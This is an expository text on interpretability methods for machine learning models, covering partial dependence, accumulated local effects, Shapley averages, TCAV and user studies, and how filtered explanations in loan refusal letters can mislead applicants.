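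Partial dependence has a separate problem when features go together. To plot the effect of income, an analyst has to assign an income of 15,000 a year even to applicants with mortgages of 900,000. The training data contain nobody like this, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still enter the average. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects* to avoid this:

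1. Divide the feature's range into intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a recent application, uses 20, with boundaries at quantiles of the data.
2. For each person whose own value lies in an interval, run the model with the value moved to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and take the difference.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval upwards, and shift the finished curve so that its mean is 0.

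Each person's values stay nearly realistic throughout. Taking differences for the same person also cancels out the contribution of everything else about them. Averaging the outputs of people at each income level would mix the effect of income with the effects of whatever varies with it.

Herbinger and colleagues compared partial dependence and accumulated local effects on simulated data in which one feature's effect reversed depending on the sign of another. They tested how well their algorithm identified this other feature using each method. The methods worked equally well when the correlation between the two features was 0.7 or lower. At 0.9, with a neural network as the model, the algorithm chose correctly in all 30 runs with accumulated local effects but in only 70% of them with partial dependence.

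However, differences can still cancel out in accumulated local effects. Employment type has two values, so it has only one interval. Half the applicants in that interval have a difference of +4 and half have a difference of −4, so the average is zero and the curve is flat again.

### Averaged attributions

Averaging local attributions over many inputs also gives a global explanation. In the loan score, the Shapley value of employment type is *el*, which is 1 for half the applicants and −1 for the others, so its signed average is 0. The Shapley value of the repayment record is 3*r*, and its signed average is also 0. If the features are independent and the inputs and baseline come from the same population, signed Shapley values average zero for every feature, because they measure departures from the average output. The signed average is therefore the same for the most important feature as for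 one that the model never uses.

Analysts usually average the absolute values instead:

importance of feature *j* = (1/*N*) Σ |*φⱼ*(*xᵢ*)|

For the loan score, the averages are then 3 for the repayment record, 1 for employment type and 1 for loan length. They correctly show that employment type matters, but not whether a salaried job helps or harms, or that this depends on the length of the loan. The repayment record's average is three times that of employment type, but switching the repayment record changes a score by 6, while switching employment type changes it by 4. An average of 1 could also come from a feature that contributes 10 points for one applicant in ten and nothing for the rest.

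The figure of 1 depends on how a method credits interactions. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that give a feature none, part or all of the effect it has jointly with others. For employment type, these methods give average absolute values of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. If the lender explains long and short loans separately, the score is 3*r* + 2*e* in one region and 3*r* − 2*e* in the other. All three kinds of method then give employment type an average absolute value of 2, and the direction of its effect is clear within each region. *GRANITE* searches automatically for regions in which methods agree. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also divides the inputs into regions, and measures a feature's importance in each one by how much the error rises without that feature. Such explanations stay readable only if a few regions are enough, which is unlikely for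 a model whose interactions involve dozens of features.

Correlated features are another source of disagreement. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that with such features, marginal and conditional measures of importance often give drastically different results. Averaging does not remove the difference. For the earlier lender that scores only repayment records, employment type still gets 0 under the marginal measure and 1.5 under the conditional one.

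Analysts often use low averages to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that even an average of exactly zero does not justify this. Their example has data on a ring, and a smaller one works in the same way. Suppose that two features take only four equally common pairs of values:

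| Pair | Model's output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 |

Without the first feature, nobody could tell an output of 1 from −1. But marginal Shapley values also use the model's outputs on pairs that never occur. If the model outputs −3 for (1, 1) and (1, −1), 3 for (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 for (0, 0), then the first feature's Shapley value is 0 for all four pairs that do occur. At (1, 0), for instance, learning the first feature before the second lowers the expected output by 1, and learning it after the second raises it by 1.

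Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to discard if its Shapley values are zero on every combination of the features' individual values, including values that never occur together. An analyst can apply this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the Shapley values. The researchers constructed their counterexample deliberately, so it shows that the usual practice is not guaranteed to be safe, but it does not show that the practice often fails.

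### Concepts instead of features

Averaging attributions makes little sense for photographs, because the same pixel may belong to a zebra in one picture and to grass in the next. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", to measure how a class of images depends on a concept such as "striped". An analyst collects examples of the concept, perhaps 30 pictures, together with a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations at a chosen layer, and the direction *v* perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. For each picture *x* of a zebra, the sensitivity *S*(*x*) is the rate at which the network's zebra score rises as the activation moves in direction *v*. The TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity:

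TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Random pictures would also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random sets. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They found that "striped" mattered for zebras and "red" for fire engines in two widely used image classifiers.

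The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the class score, not by how much. A concept that very slightly raises the zebra score in 90% of pictures and sharply lowers it in the rest gets a TCAV score of 0.9. Opposite effects can also cancel, as they do in partial dependence. If employment type were a concept, moving towards "salaried" would raise the model's score for approved applicants with long loans and lower it for those with short ones. These two groups are the same size in the original loan population, so the TCAV score would be 0.5 and the test would detect no relation.

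The result also depends on the examples that define the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, possibly because the pictures used to define "CEO" contained suits and ties. A score for "CEO" may therefore partly measure the network's sensitivity to clothing.

### How hard it is to find a sufficient set of features

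Most of the methods described so far don't guarantee that the features they omit are irrelevant. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that do. A set of features is *locally sufficient* for an input if fixing those features at their values in that input guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. It is *globally sufficient* if it is locally sufficient for every possible input. These definitions don't use a data distribution, so an input that never occurs in practice counts as much as a common one.

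In the loan example, a poor repayment record is sufficient for a refusal, because no combination of the other features can raise the score to 2. When the lender refuses an applicant with a good record, employment type and loan length are together sufficient for the refusal. The only globally sufficient set contains all three features. It includes employment type, even though that feature's partial dependence is flat, because changing employment type alone reverses the decision for some applicants.

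Bassan and colleagues compare how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set, using the standard classes of computational complexity:

| Model | Smallest local set | Smallest global set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of features. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

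For a linear model, the weights and the input's values give each feature's exact contribution to a decision. To explain one decision, an algorithm can select the features with the strongest contributions until the rest cannot overturn the result. A global explanation needs a single set of features that works for all inputs, and checking such a set is as hard as deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target (the subset sum problem).

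For trees and networks, one input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, and finding the smallest may require searching through them. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is only one minimal global set, so an algorithm can try removing each feature in turn, in any order, and always reach the same answer. The global problem remains hard for networks because even checking a single set is coNP-complete.

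Global explanations of networks can still be hard to obtain despite this result. The removal procedure needs one check per feature, and each check requires a proof about every possible input. Verification software can sometimes supply such proofs for small networks, but a photograph with thousands of pixels would need thousands of them. How local and global explanations compare also depends on the question. Deciding whether a feature is necessary to a network's prediction takes polynomial time for one input, but is coNP-complete for all inputs.

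These worst-case results apply only to exact answers, so they don't limit how quickly someone can fit a surrogate or estimate an average attribution. They also have little bearing on whether a person would find the explanation useful. For example, a pixel belongs to an image classifier's global set if altering it could change the decision on at least one possible image, even one of random static, so the set may contain nearly every pixel.

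## What one kind of explanation can tell you about the other

A bank employee who wants to know how a model treats self-employed applicants may have only explanations of individual decisions. A refused applicant may have only the bank's website, which names repayment history as the most important factor in its decisions, and no explanation of their own refusal. Both have to infer one kind of explanation from the other.

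The inference from cases to the model usually has this form:

1. In these cases, the explanations show feature X mattering.
2. These cases are typical.
3. Therefore the model generally relies on X.

The conclusion that X matters can be wrong because the cases are unusual, or because a large attribution does not show that X matters in the sense the reader means. Looking at more cases can correct for an unusual sample, but it does not change what an attribution means.

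### Are the cases typical?

Suppose a reader draws *n* cases at random and X has a large attribution in all of them. If X lacks a large attribution in a share *p* of all inputs, the chance of drawing no exceptions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 30% of inputs are exceptions, three random cases will include none of them 34% of the time. If the reader rules out any share that would produce a sample without exceptions less than 5% of the time, exceptions could still make up as much as 95% of inputs after one case, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty.

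In the loan score, 3*r* + 2*el*, the Shapley value of a salaried job is 1 for an applicant who wants a long loan and −1 for one who wants a short loan. In a random sample of three salaried applicants, there is a one in eight chance that all three want long loans. A reader who saw only those three explanations would conclude that a salaried job raises the score, which is wrong for half of all salaried applicants. A larger sample would probably include negative values, but the reader could miss them by averaging the values instead of reading each one, since opposite signs cancel.

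Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, also proposed a method of choosing cases for someone who has time to inspect only a few. SP-LIME (the letters stand for "submodular pick") works in four steps:

1. Run LIME on many inputs and enter the absolute weights in a table *W*, with a row for each input and a column for each feature.
2. Give each feature *j* an overall importance *Iⱼ* = √(Σ *Wᵢⱼ*), where the sum runs over the inputs.
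3. Choose the input whose explanation covers the most importance, adding up *Iⱼ* for every feature with a non-zero weight.
4. Keep adding the input that covers the most importance not yet covered, until the set reaches the number of cases the reader can inspect.

Suppose that there are four film reviews and that every non-zero weight is 1 in absolute value:

| Review | Words with a non-zero weight |
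|---|---|
| A | superb, touching |
| B | superb, touching |
| C | superb, recommend |
| D | dull, slow |

"Superb" has an importance of √3, or 1.73, "touching" has 1.41, and the other words have 1 each. If the reader can inspect two reviews, SP-LIME first picks A, which ties with B for the highest total importance, 3.15. B would then add nothing, C would add 1 and D would add 2, so it picks D. Together, A and D contain four of the five words that the classifier responds to. But half the selection is unfavourable, compared with a quarter of all the reviews. SP-LIME selects for variety, so a reader who treats its selection as a typical sample will misjudge how often each pattern occurs.

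### Writing the general rule down

A reader's general impression is hard to check while it stays vague. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, turn such impressions into explicit rules about attributions. Each rule specifies the words it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. Three measures then describe its quality:

- *coverage* is the share of all words in the data to which the rule applies;
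- *validity* is the share of those words whose attributions fall in the range;
- *sharpness* is 1 minus the chance that an attribution drawn at random from the whole data would fall in the range.

A range wide enough to include every attribution is always valid, but its sharpness is zero.

One of Zhou and colleagues' two tasks was to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" an attribution of 0.48, which might suggest that the classifier gives strongly positive words a large weight. The corresponding rule is that words more positive than "memorable" have attributions between 0.48 and 1. It covers 1.6% of words and is valid for only 3.1% of those. To reach 90% validity, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which reduced the sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. Another natural guess, that words like "the" and "of" have attributions within 0.05 of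 zero, held for 64% of them.

The researchers also simulated readers who inspect 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences and form rules about strongly positive words and about common function words. With ten sentences, the only procedure that produced a rule with more than 80% validity used random sentences and fitted the range for function words to the middle 90% of the observed attributions. Rules based partly on prior beliefs, such as that more positive words have higher attributions, did poorly. SP-LIME chose sentences with more varied words, but they under-represented common words, so the resulting rules were generally less valid than those from random sentences.

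Working more carefully with 300 sentences, Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules that together covered every word. On 1,910 other sentences, the rules had a validity of 89% and a sharpness of 26%. This is a modest result, because a random attribution would have fallen in the predicted range about 74% of the time. The range for weakly positive words had to run from −0.11 to 1 because some of them counted against a positive prediction. Function words tended to have positive attributions. The researchers' explanation is that SHAP masks words out, and the classifier gives more negative predictions for the ungrammatical sentences that remain.

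The other task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, with LIME as the explanation method. Zhou and colleagues expected a word that appears in both questions to have similar attributions in each. At 90% validity, the two attributions were within 0.07 of each other when the classifier answered "no", but only within 0.18 when it answered "yes". For words that appear in only one question, they found a fairly narrow range of attributions for "no" answers and no useful range for "yes" answers. They suggest that the classifier answers "no" by default, so single words have little effect, while a "yes" depends on every part of both questions. A reader who had studied only rejected pairs would have learned a rule that fails on accepted ones.

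Each set of rules took about three hours to write, and somebody must first choose the properties the rules use, such as a word's sentiment score. The method also takes the attributions as given. A rule that correctly predicts SHAP values may still mislead anyone who misunderstands what a SHAP value implies about the model.

### Does the attribution show that the feature matters?

When people say "income matters", they often mean that the score would change if income changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether a reader can infer this from an attribution. Their main theorem covers methods that share the completeness of integrated gradients and are also *linear*, meaning that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own term were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley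 values both meet these conditions.

A model with a single feature is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that a lender scores applicants by income alone, that five incomes are equally common, and that the baseline is the average over all five. Completeness then fixes the attribution for an applicant who earns 40,000: it is that applicant's score minus the average score. Here are four possible models:

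| Model | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Average | Attribution at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 | −2 |

Earning 10,000 more would raise the applicant's score under model A, lower it under B and leave it unchanged under C, yet the attribution is 2 in all three. Model D gives the same scores as A for incomes from 30,000 to 50,000, but its attribution is −2 because its scores for the lowest and highest incomes raise the average.

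A reader who knows only that the attribution is 2 has to give the same answer for A and B, and will be wrong about one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every attribution value and for any two kinds of local behaviour that the reader wants to tell apart. They state the consequence as a limit on any test that uses the attribution alone:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

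A reader may want to know whether the score rises or falls with income. Specificity is then the lowest chance of a correct answer across all models in which the score rises, and sensitivity is the lowest chance across all models in which it falls. Answering by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood that interests the reader, such as the incomes of 20,000 and 60,000 here. It also requires the family of possible models to be flexible enough to take almost any shape outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks of moderate size are. A reader who knows that the model is linear can calculate the slope from the attribution, the applicant's income and the baseline. The theorem also does not apply to gradients if the change in question is small enough, because gradients measure the effect of such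 changes.

The limit concerns the worst possible models, and networks trained on real data may be better behaved. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether increasing or decreasing it gave the higher average output. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted that direction at close to chance level in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was near chance.

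The experiment relied on reading a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. Shapley values are not defined that way, so the result is mainly evidence against a common way of using them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example from medicine, a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. The counterexample from Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that even attributions of exactly zero on every input in the data would not have justified that conclusion.

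Running the model on changed inputs is a more reliable way to answer such questions. In the income example, comparing the scores at 30,000 and 50,000 gives the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs are needed to detect, with more than 90% probability, whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. Ten features that may act together require about 20,000 runs, while their formula gives five runs for one feature.

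*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that failures on complex functions are less surprising than failures on simple ones. It proves that attributions to single features also fail for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed in those cases. It also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for suggesting no clear way forward, but they do propose running the model repeatedly.

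Correlation between features can also make rankings unreliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly related features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations with two correlated features of equal effect, the SHAP ranking flipped about half the time. So when readers are told that "the model relies on X", X may have ranked above a related feature only by chance.

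In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) identify what a reader would need to know besides the explanation. They start with all the models the reader considers possible and keep those that agree with the observed prediction. An explanation is *informative* if it further restricts how the remaining models could classify a random sample of other inputs. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow enough. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the reader knows that its slope and curvature are low.

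Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so without some limit on the model's complexity, even many local explanations cannot guarantee any conclusion about its other predictions. A reader can still estimate how often a pattern occurs by sampling at random, as Zhou and colleagues did, but the estimate applies only to the attributions.

### From a general rule to one person

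The reverse inference, from what the model generally relies on to what explains one person's result, can fail. In the loan score, the repayment record has the largest average absolute Shapley value. At the approval threshold of 2, the lender refuses six of the eight equally common kinds of applicant, and two of those six have good repayment records. If every refusal letter named the most important feature overall, a third of the letters would give the repayment record as the reason for refusal when it was the one thing in the applicant's favour.

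A general statement that holds without exception also holds for each individual case. If a poor repayment record always leads to a refusal, any applicant with a poor record will be refused. A statement that holds for 90% of applicants supports only a probable conclusion about one of them, and anything else the reader knows about that person can change the probability. An average does not support even a probable conclusion unless the reader knows how widely the individual values vary around it.

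*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) shows that variation for image classifiers by combining TCAV with integrated gradients. Its score for one image measures how much of the change in an output such as "zebra", between a baseline and that image, comes from movement in the direction of a concept such as "striped". The global score is the average over many images. Both scores use the same scale, so a reader can see where one image falls among the others of its class. In a hand-picked close-up of a zebra, "striped" scored higher than it did for the class as a whole, while "horse" counted for more when the animal was far away.

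The combination also corrected an error in the global explanations. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether a bar was horizontal or vertical, a task in which colour was irrelevant. Ordinary TCAV found a significant effect of colour in two of the network's three layers, because it does not account for the size of each effect. The combined score for colour was close to zero. A reader who trusted the ordinary TCAV result would have applied a false general rule to every image.

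### What readers infer

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice which questions an explanation leaves unanswered. The 200 participants, most of whom had no technical background, saw explanations of a model that estimated the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The model was either a logistic regression or a small decision tree, so the explanations could be exactly faithful and any misunderstanding had to come from the reader.

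Each participant saw two global explanations (a ranking of feature importance and the structure of the model itself) and two local ones (a counterfactual and a chart of how one patient's prediction varied with two features). For each explanation, they answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, one that the explanation confirmed or contradicted and one that it did not settle.

When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement true or false, 85% of answers were correct with the chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. Guessing between "true" and "false" would have given 50%. When the explanation didn't give enough information, accuracy was 39% with the counterfactual and significantly lower with the other three. The chart and the ranking were the easiest to understand, but readers often drew unsupported conclusions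 from them.

One of the open statements was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The ranking did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, but many participants inferred a direction anyway. They were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Participants who did well on the settled statements were no less likely to make this mistake.

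Part of the effect may come from the format of the questions. Participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight statements on average, although it was correct for four, and people may hesitate to give that answer in a quiz. Xuan and colleagues describe errors both from global to local and from local to global, but their study tests the second kind less well. The open statements about the local explanations concerned which features mattered most for the same patient and did not require a conclusion about the model's behaviour towards other patients.

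Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, directly studied how people infer a model's global behaviour from local explanations. They looked for an *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to believe they understand something complex until they have to explain it or use their understanding. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default for each. Colours showed the SHAP value of every feature, and participants could load more requests or make up their own. Afterwards they described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions that asked them to predict its output, and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

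Among 107 people recruited online, the average rating was 4.33 before they saw any explanations, 4.75 after they explored them and 3.64 after they saw their test results. Among 40 people who worked with a moderator, the average fell from 4.60 after they explored the explanations to 3.73 at the end. On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group answered 2.85, while guessing would have given 1.86.

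These figures show overconfidence, but SHAP may have caused little of it, because the online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 without any explanations. Everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values, so the study also cannot show whether the values improved people's predictions.

Six participants thought aloud, which showed more clearly how they made the inference. All of them noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They remembered surprising effects as short rules, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also contributed. Chromik and colleagues report that some found it hard to tell when an unusual case justified a general conclusion.

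Even people with training in machine learning have difficulty applying explanations to new cases. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues gave 46 of them LIME or SHAP explanations for three flats that a model had classed as low-priced, then asked how the same features affected two other flats in that class. With SHAP, participants did significantly worse on the flat closer to the boundary between classes. People in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so Jalali and colleagues replaced the names with labels like "F1". Readers outside a laboratory see the real names and may also rely on their own ideas.

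Schrouff and colleagues compared global explanations with a combination of both kinds. They recruited 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". All of them received basic facts about the classifier and a few examples of its predictions:

| Explanations provided | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
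| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

The global scores gave the average effect of concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" on the zebra output. They did not help and may have done slight harm. The researchers point out that global explanations were at a disadvantage because every question was about a single picture and many of the pictures were hard even for people to label.

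The gain from adding local explanations is also hard to interpret. Schrouff and colleagues computed the local scores from the classifier's response to the picture in question, so the scores could reveal its answer. For example, every concept scored zero for a cross between a donkey and a zebra, and the classifier's answer was "not zebra". On the 11 pictures that the classifier got wrong, participants' accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. Some participants reported weighting the local scores by the global ones, but no group received local explanations alone, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of combining the two from the benefit of having a local explanation at all.

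## What explanation filters do

In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, participants could see the SHAP value of every feature. Someone who receives a refusal letter sees only a few reasons, and the lender has to choose them. Suppose that a lender's model uses eight features, and that an explanation method divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among them:

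| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Income | −0.6 |
| Debt | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.4 |
| Local unemployment | −0.3 |
| Local house prices | −0.3 |
| Default rate in the postcode | −0.3 |
| Distance to the nearest branch | −0.3 |
| Savings | +1.2 |
| **Total** | **−1.5** |

The applicant scores 1.5 points below the reference applicant, and the lender refuses the loan. We assume every number in the table is correct, so anything misleading in the letter comes from what the lender does to the list.

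### Cutting, grouping and averaging

The simplest filter keeps only the features with the largest attributions. A letter with the three strongest reasons against the applicant lists income, debt and missed payments, which account for 1.5 of the 2.7 points against the applicant, or 56%. The letter omits location because each of the four location features has a smaller attribution than any of those three. Together, though, the location features took away 1.2 points, twice as much as income.

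The attributions of the three features in the letter add up to −1.5, the same as the total for all the features, because the two that the letter omits, location and savings, cancel out. An applicant who was given these numbers with the reasons and added them up would have good grounds for thinking the list complete.

Cutting an explanation to its top features leaves out more when a model has many features with small effects. If three features subtract 0.6 points each and 200 others subtract 0.05 each, the top three account for only 15% of the negative weight.

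Grouping adds up the attributions of related features before ranking them. It moves location to the top of the applicant's list, but it hides which location feature counted against the applicant. Positive and negative attributions within a group also cancel out. Suppose the lender also combines income, debt, missed payments and savings into a "finances" group, which totals −0.3. Location now accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 points, so the letter would give where the applicant lives as the main reason for the refusal. The sums are correct, but the applicant would not learn that income, debt and missed payments had taken away more points than location did.

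With Shapley values, the result can also depend on when the lender groups the features. If an effect appears only when three features are all known, each feature receives a third of it, so adding two of these shares afterwards gives the pair two thirds. If the method instead treats the pair as one feature from the start, only two features share the effect and the pair receives half.

Splitting a feature has the opposite effect to grouping. If the lender's database records salary and bonus separately and each has an attribution of −0.3, income no longer stands out from the location features. Whether a subject appears in the letter can therefore depend on how many columns the database has for it.

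Averaging is easy to confuse with grouping because both replace several numbers with one. The four location features average −0.3, which ranks last among the reasons against the applicant, but sum to −1.2, which ranks first. Averaging over many applicants also makes positive and negative attributions cancel, as they did for employment type in the loan score.

| What the lender does before choosing three reasons | Reasons in the letter | Share of the 2.7 negative points |
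|---|---|---|
| Leaves the features as they are | income, debt, missed payments | 56% |
| Adds up the location features | location, income, debt | 85% |
| Averages the location features | income, debt, missed payments | 56% |
| Splits income into salary and bonus | debt, missed payments, one of six features tied at −0.3 | 44% |

### Heat maps, diagrams, examples and prose

A heat map of an image starts with one attribution for each pixel, and the result often looks speckled. Smoothing replaces each pixel's attribution with an average over its neighbourhood. This removes fine detail, including the contrast between neighbouring pixels with opposite effects. For example, a pixel at +5 and one beside it at −5 average to 0, the same as two pixels that the network ignored.

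Clipping caps attribution values so that a few extreme pixels don't leave the rest of the map almost blank. With a cap of 10, pixels with attributions of 10 and 100 get the same colour. Some displays also scale each map's colours to its own largest value, so a map in which no region mattered much can look as vivid as one in which a single region decided the output.

A heat map has lost information even before anyone smooths or clips it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network detects many patterns on the way to its output, and that the map adds up their contributions at each pixel. The reader can see where the network found something important but not what it found. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier assigned three portraits to different age groups, and all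 three maps highlighted the eyes. Further analysis linked the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest partly to heavy wrinkles around the eyes.

Achtibat and colleagues compute a separate map for each channel, a set of internal units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map marked the bird's head as most relevant, especially the black eye and a red stripe. In the separate maps, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture, which two channels detected on the bird's body. Like location in the refusal letter, the dots contributed heavily to the result but were hard to see in the ordinary map. The researchers chose names such as "dots" and "red spot" themselves after looking at example images, so those names are also a filter.

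Pruning a diagram of a network's internal parts removes the weaker connections, which may add up to more than the strong ones that remain. When an internal unit is illustrated with selected examples, the reader doesn't see how it responds to ordinary inputs. The examples also depend on the criterion used to select them. Achtibat and colleagues found that the images that activate a unit most are not always those in which it contributes most to the prediction.

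A filter that rewords an explanation can introduce errors as well as omissions. Rewriting an explanation as prose, for example, usually removes the numbers. The sentence "We declined your application because of your low income, your debts and your missed payments" leaves out that income counted only slightly more than debt. It also claims that the income was low, which an attribution of −0.6 does not establish.

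### A test with two models

Every filter removes part of an explanation, which is a fault only when the reader needs that part to answer a question. A practical test is to look for two models for which the answer differs but the filtered explanation is the same. If such a pair exists, the filter is unsafe for that question, because the reader cannot tell which of the two models made the decision.

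A second lender's model might use only income, debt and missed payments, with attributions of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 for the refused applicant. Both lenders would send the same letter, even if they included the numbers and the total. The top-three filter is therefore unsafe for the question "Did my location count against me?" It is safe for "Which single feature had the most negative attribution?", because income comes first for any model that produces this letter.

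The lender could add the line "other factors, −1.2 and +1.2" to cover everything else. The two lenders' letters would then differ, and the applicant would know the list was incomplete. But a lender that had used employment history instead of location could still send the same letter, so the filter would remain unsafe for the question about location. Grouping the location features before choosing the top three would solve the problem in this case.

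Knowing how the filter works can help the applicant a little. If they know that the model has eight features and that the letter lists the three most negative, they can work out that each of the other five took away at most 0.4 points, the smallest deduction listed. But those five could together have taken away up to 2.0 points, more than the 1.5 in the letter, so the applicant cannot rule out that the letter omits most of the points they lost.

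The result of the test depends on which models the reader considers possible. If an auditor had confirmed that the lender's model did not use location, the applicant could answer the question without the letter. Almost any short display is unsafe for almost any detailed question if every imaginable model counts. The test is most useful with pairs of models that a lender might really have built.

A misleading explanation can result from filtering or from an unfaithful explanation method. The earlier lender scored only repayment records, but conditional Shapley values gave half the attribution to employment type because the two features always went together. A second lender with the same data that scored only employment type, with the same weight, would get the same attributions, so displaying them in full would not reveal which feature a lender used. When two models fail the test, the next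 step is therefore to compare their raw explanations. If those differ, the filter removed the difference, and a better display can restore it. Otherwise, only a different method or more information about the model can help.

Deliberate deception is harder to identify because it depends on what someone knew and intended. A lender may have four location features because it bought data from four suppliers, or because it wanted to keep location out of its letters. The applicant would receive the same letter either way, so finding out the reason would require other evidence, such as records of why the lender chose that display.

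A display can pass the test and still be dishonest or unclear. If a lender reversed the sign of every attribution, different raw explanations would still produce different displays. A reader who knew about the reversal could recover the raw explanation, but anyone else would think that features which raised the prediction had lowered it, and vice versa. The test can show that a filter has removed the answer to a question, but not that readers will find the answer when it is still there.

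### The case for filtering

A single image classification can take billions of operations, so showing everything is rarely a workable alternative to filtering. Moruzzi, Ferrari and Riscica (2024), in *Biases, Epistemic Filters, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "epistemic filter" for whatever determines which evidence enters into a person's beliefs. The term covers cases where people dismiss evidence because they distrust the source and cases where evidence never reaches them, including when they cannot understand it. By that definition, if a lender sends an applicant the full calculation, it is still filtered by what the applicant can understand, and nobody has considered which parts the applicant needs.

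People also don't expect complete explanations from one another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people usually select one or two causes from a very large number. They also tend to explain why one event happened instead of another. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may mean "Why was I refused when my neighbour was approved?", and in that case anything the two have in common is irrelevant.

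This is a strong argument for selecting causes, but a much weaker one for selecting the largest attributions. The most relevant cause in a comparison with the neighbour might have a small attribution, and location would drop out if both live on the same street. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what they can change, such as their debts, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know about location even if they can't move. No list of three reasons will serve all these purposes, so the lender has to decide which question the letter should answer.

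Miller's conclusion is also about what people expect from explanations, and a short explanation may satisfy people even if it misleads them. Whether shorter explanations improve people's understanding is a separate question that requires experiments.

### Refusal notices in the United States

American law makes lenders filter their explanations by requiring them to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The rules set no fixed number of reasons, but in *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets this duty, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator, considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

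This view conflicts with the ban on leaving out any principal reason if there are five of them. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B*, a consultancy's guide, generally recommends giving all the reasons but tells lenders they may stop at four. That advice is safe only if the fifth reason was not principal, and the comment does not define how large a factor's effect must be to be principal.

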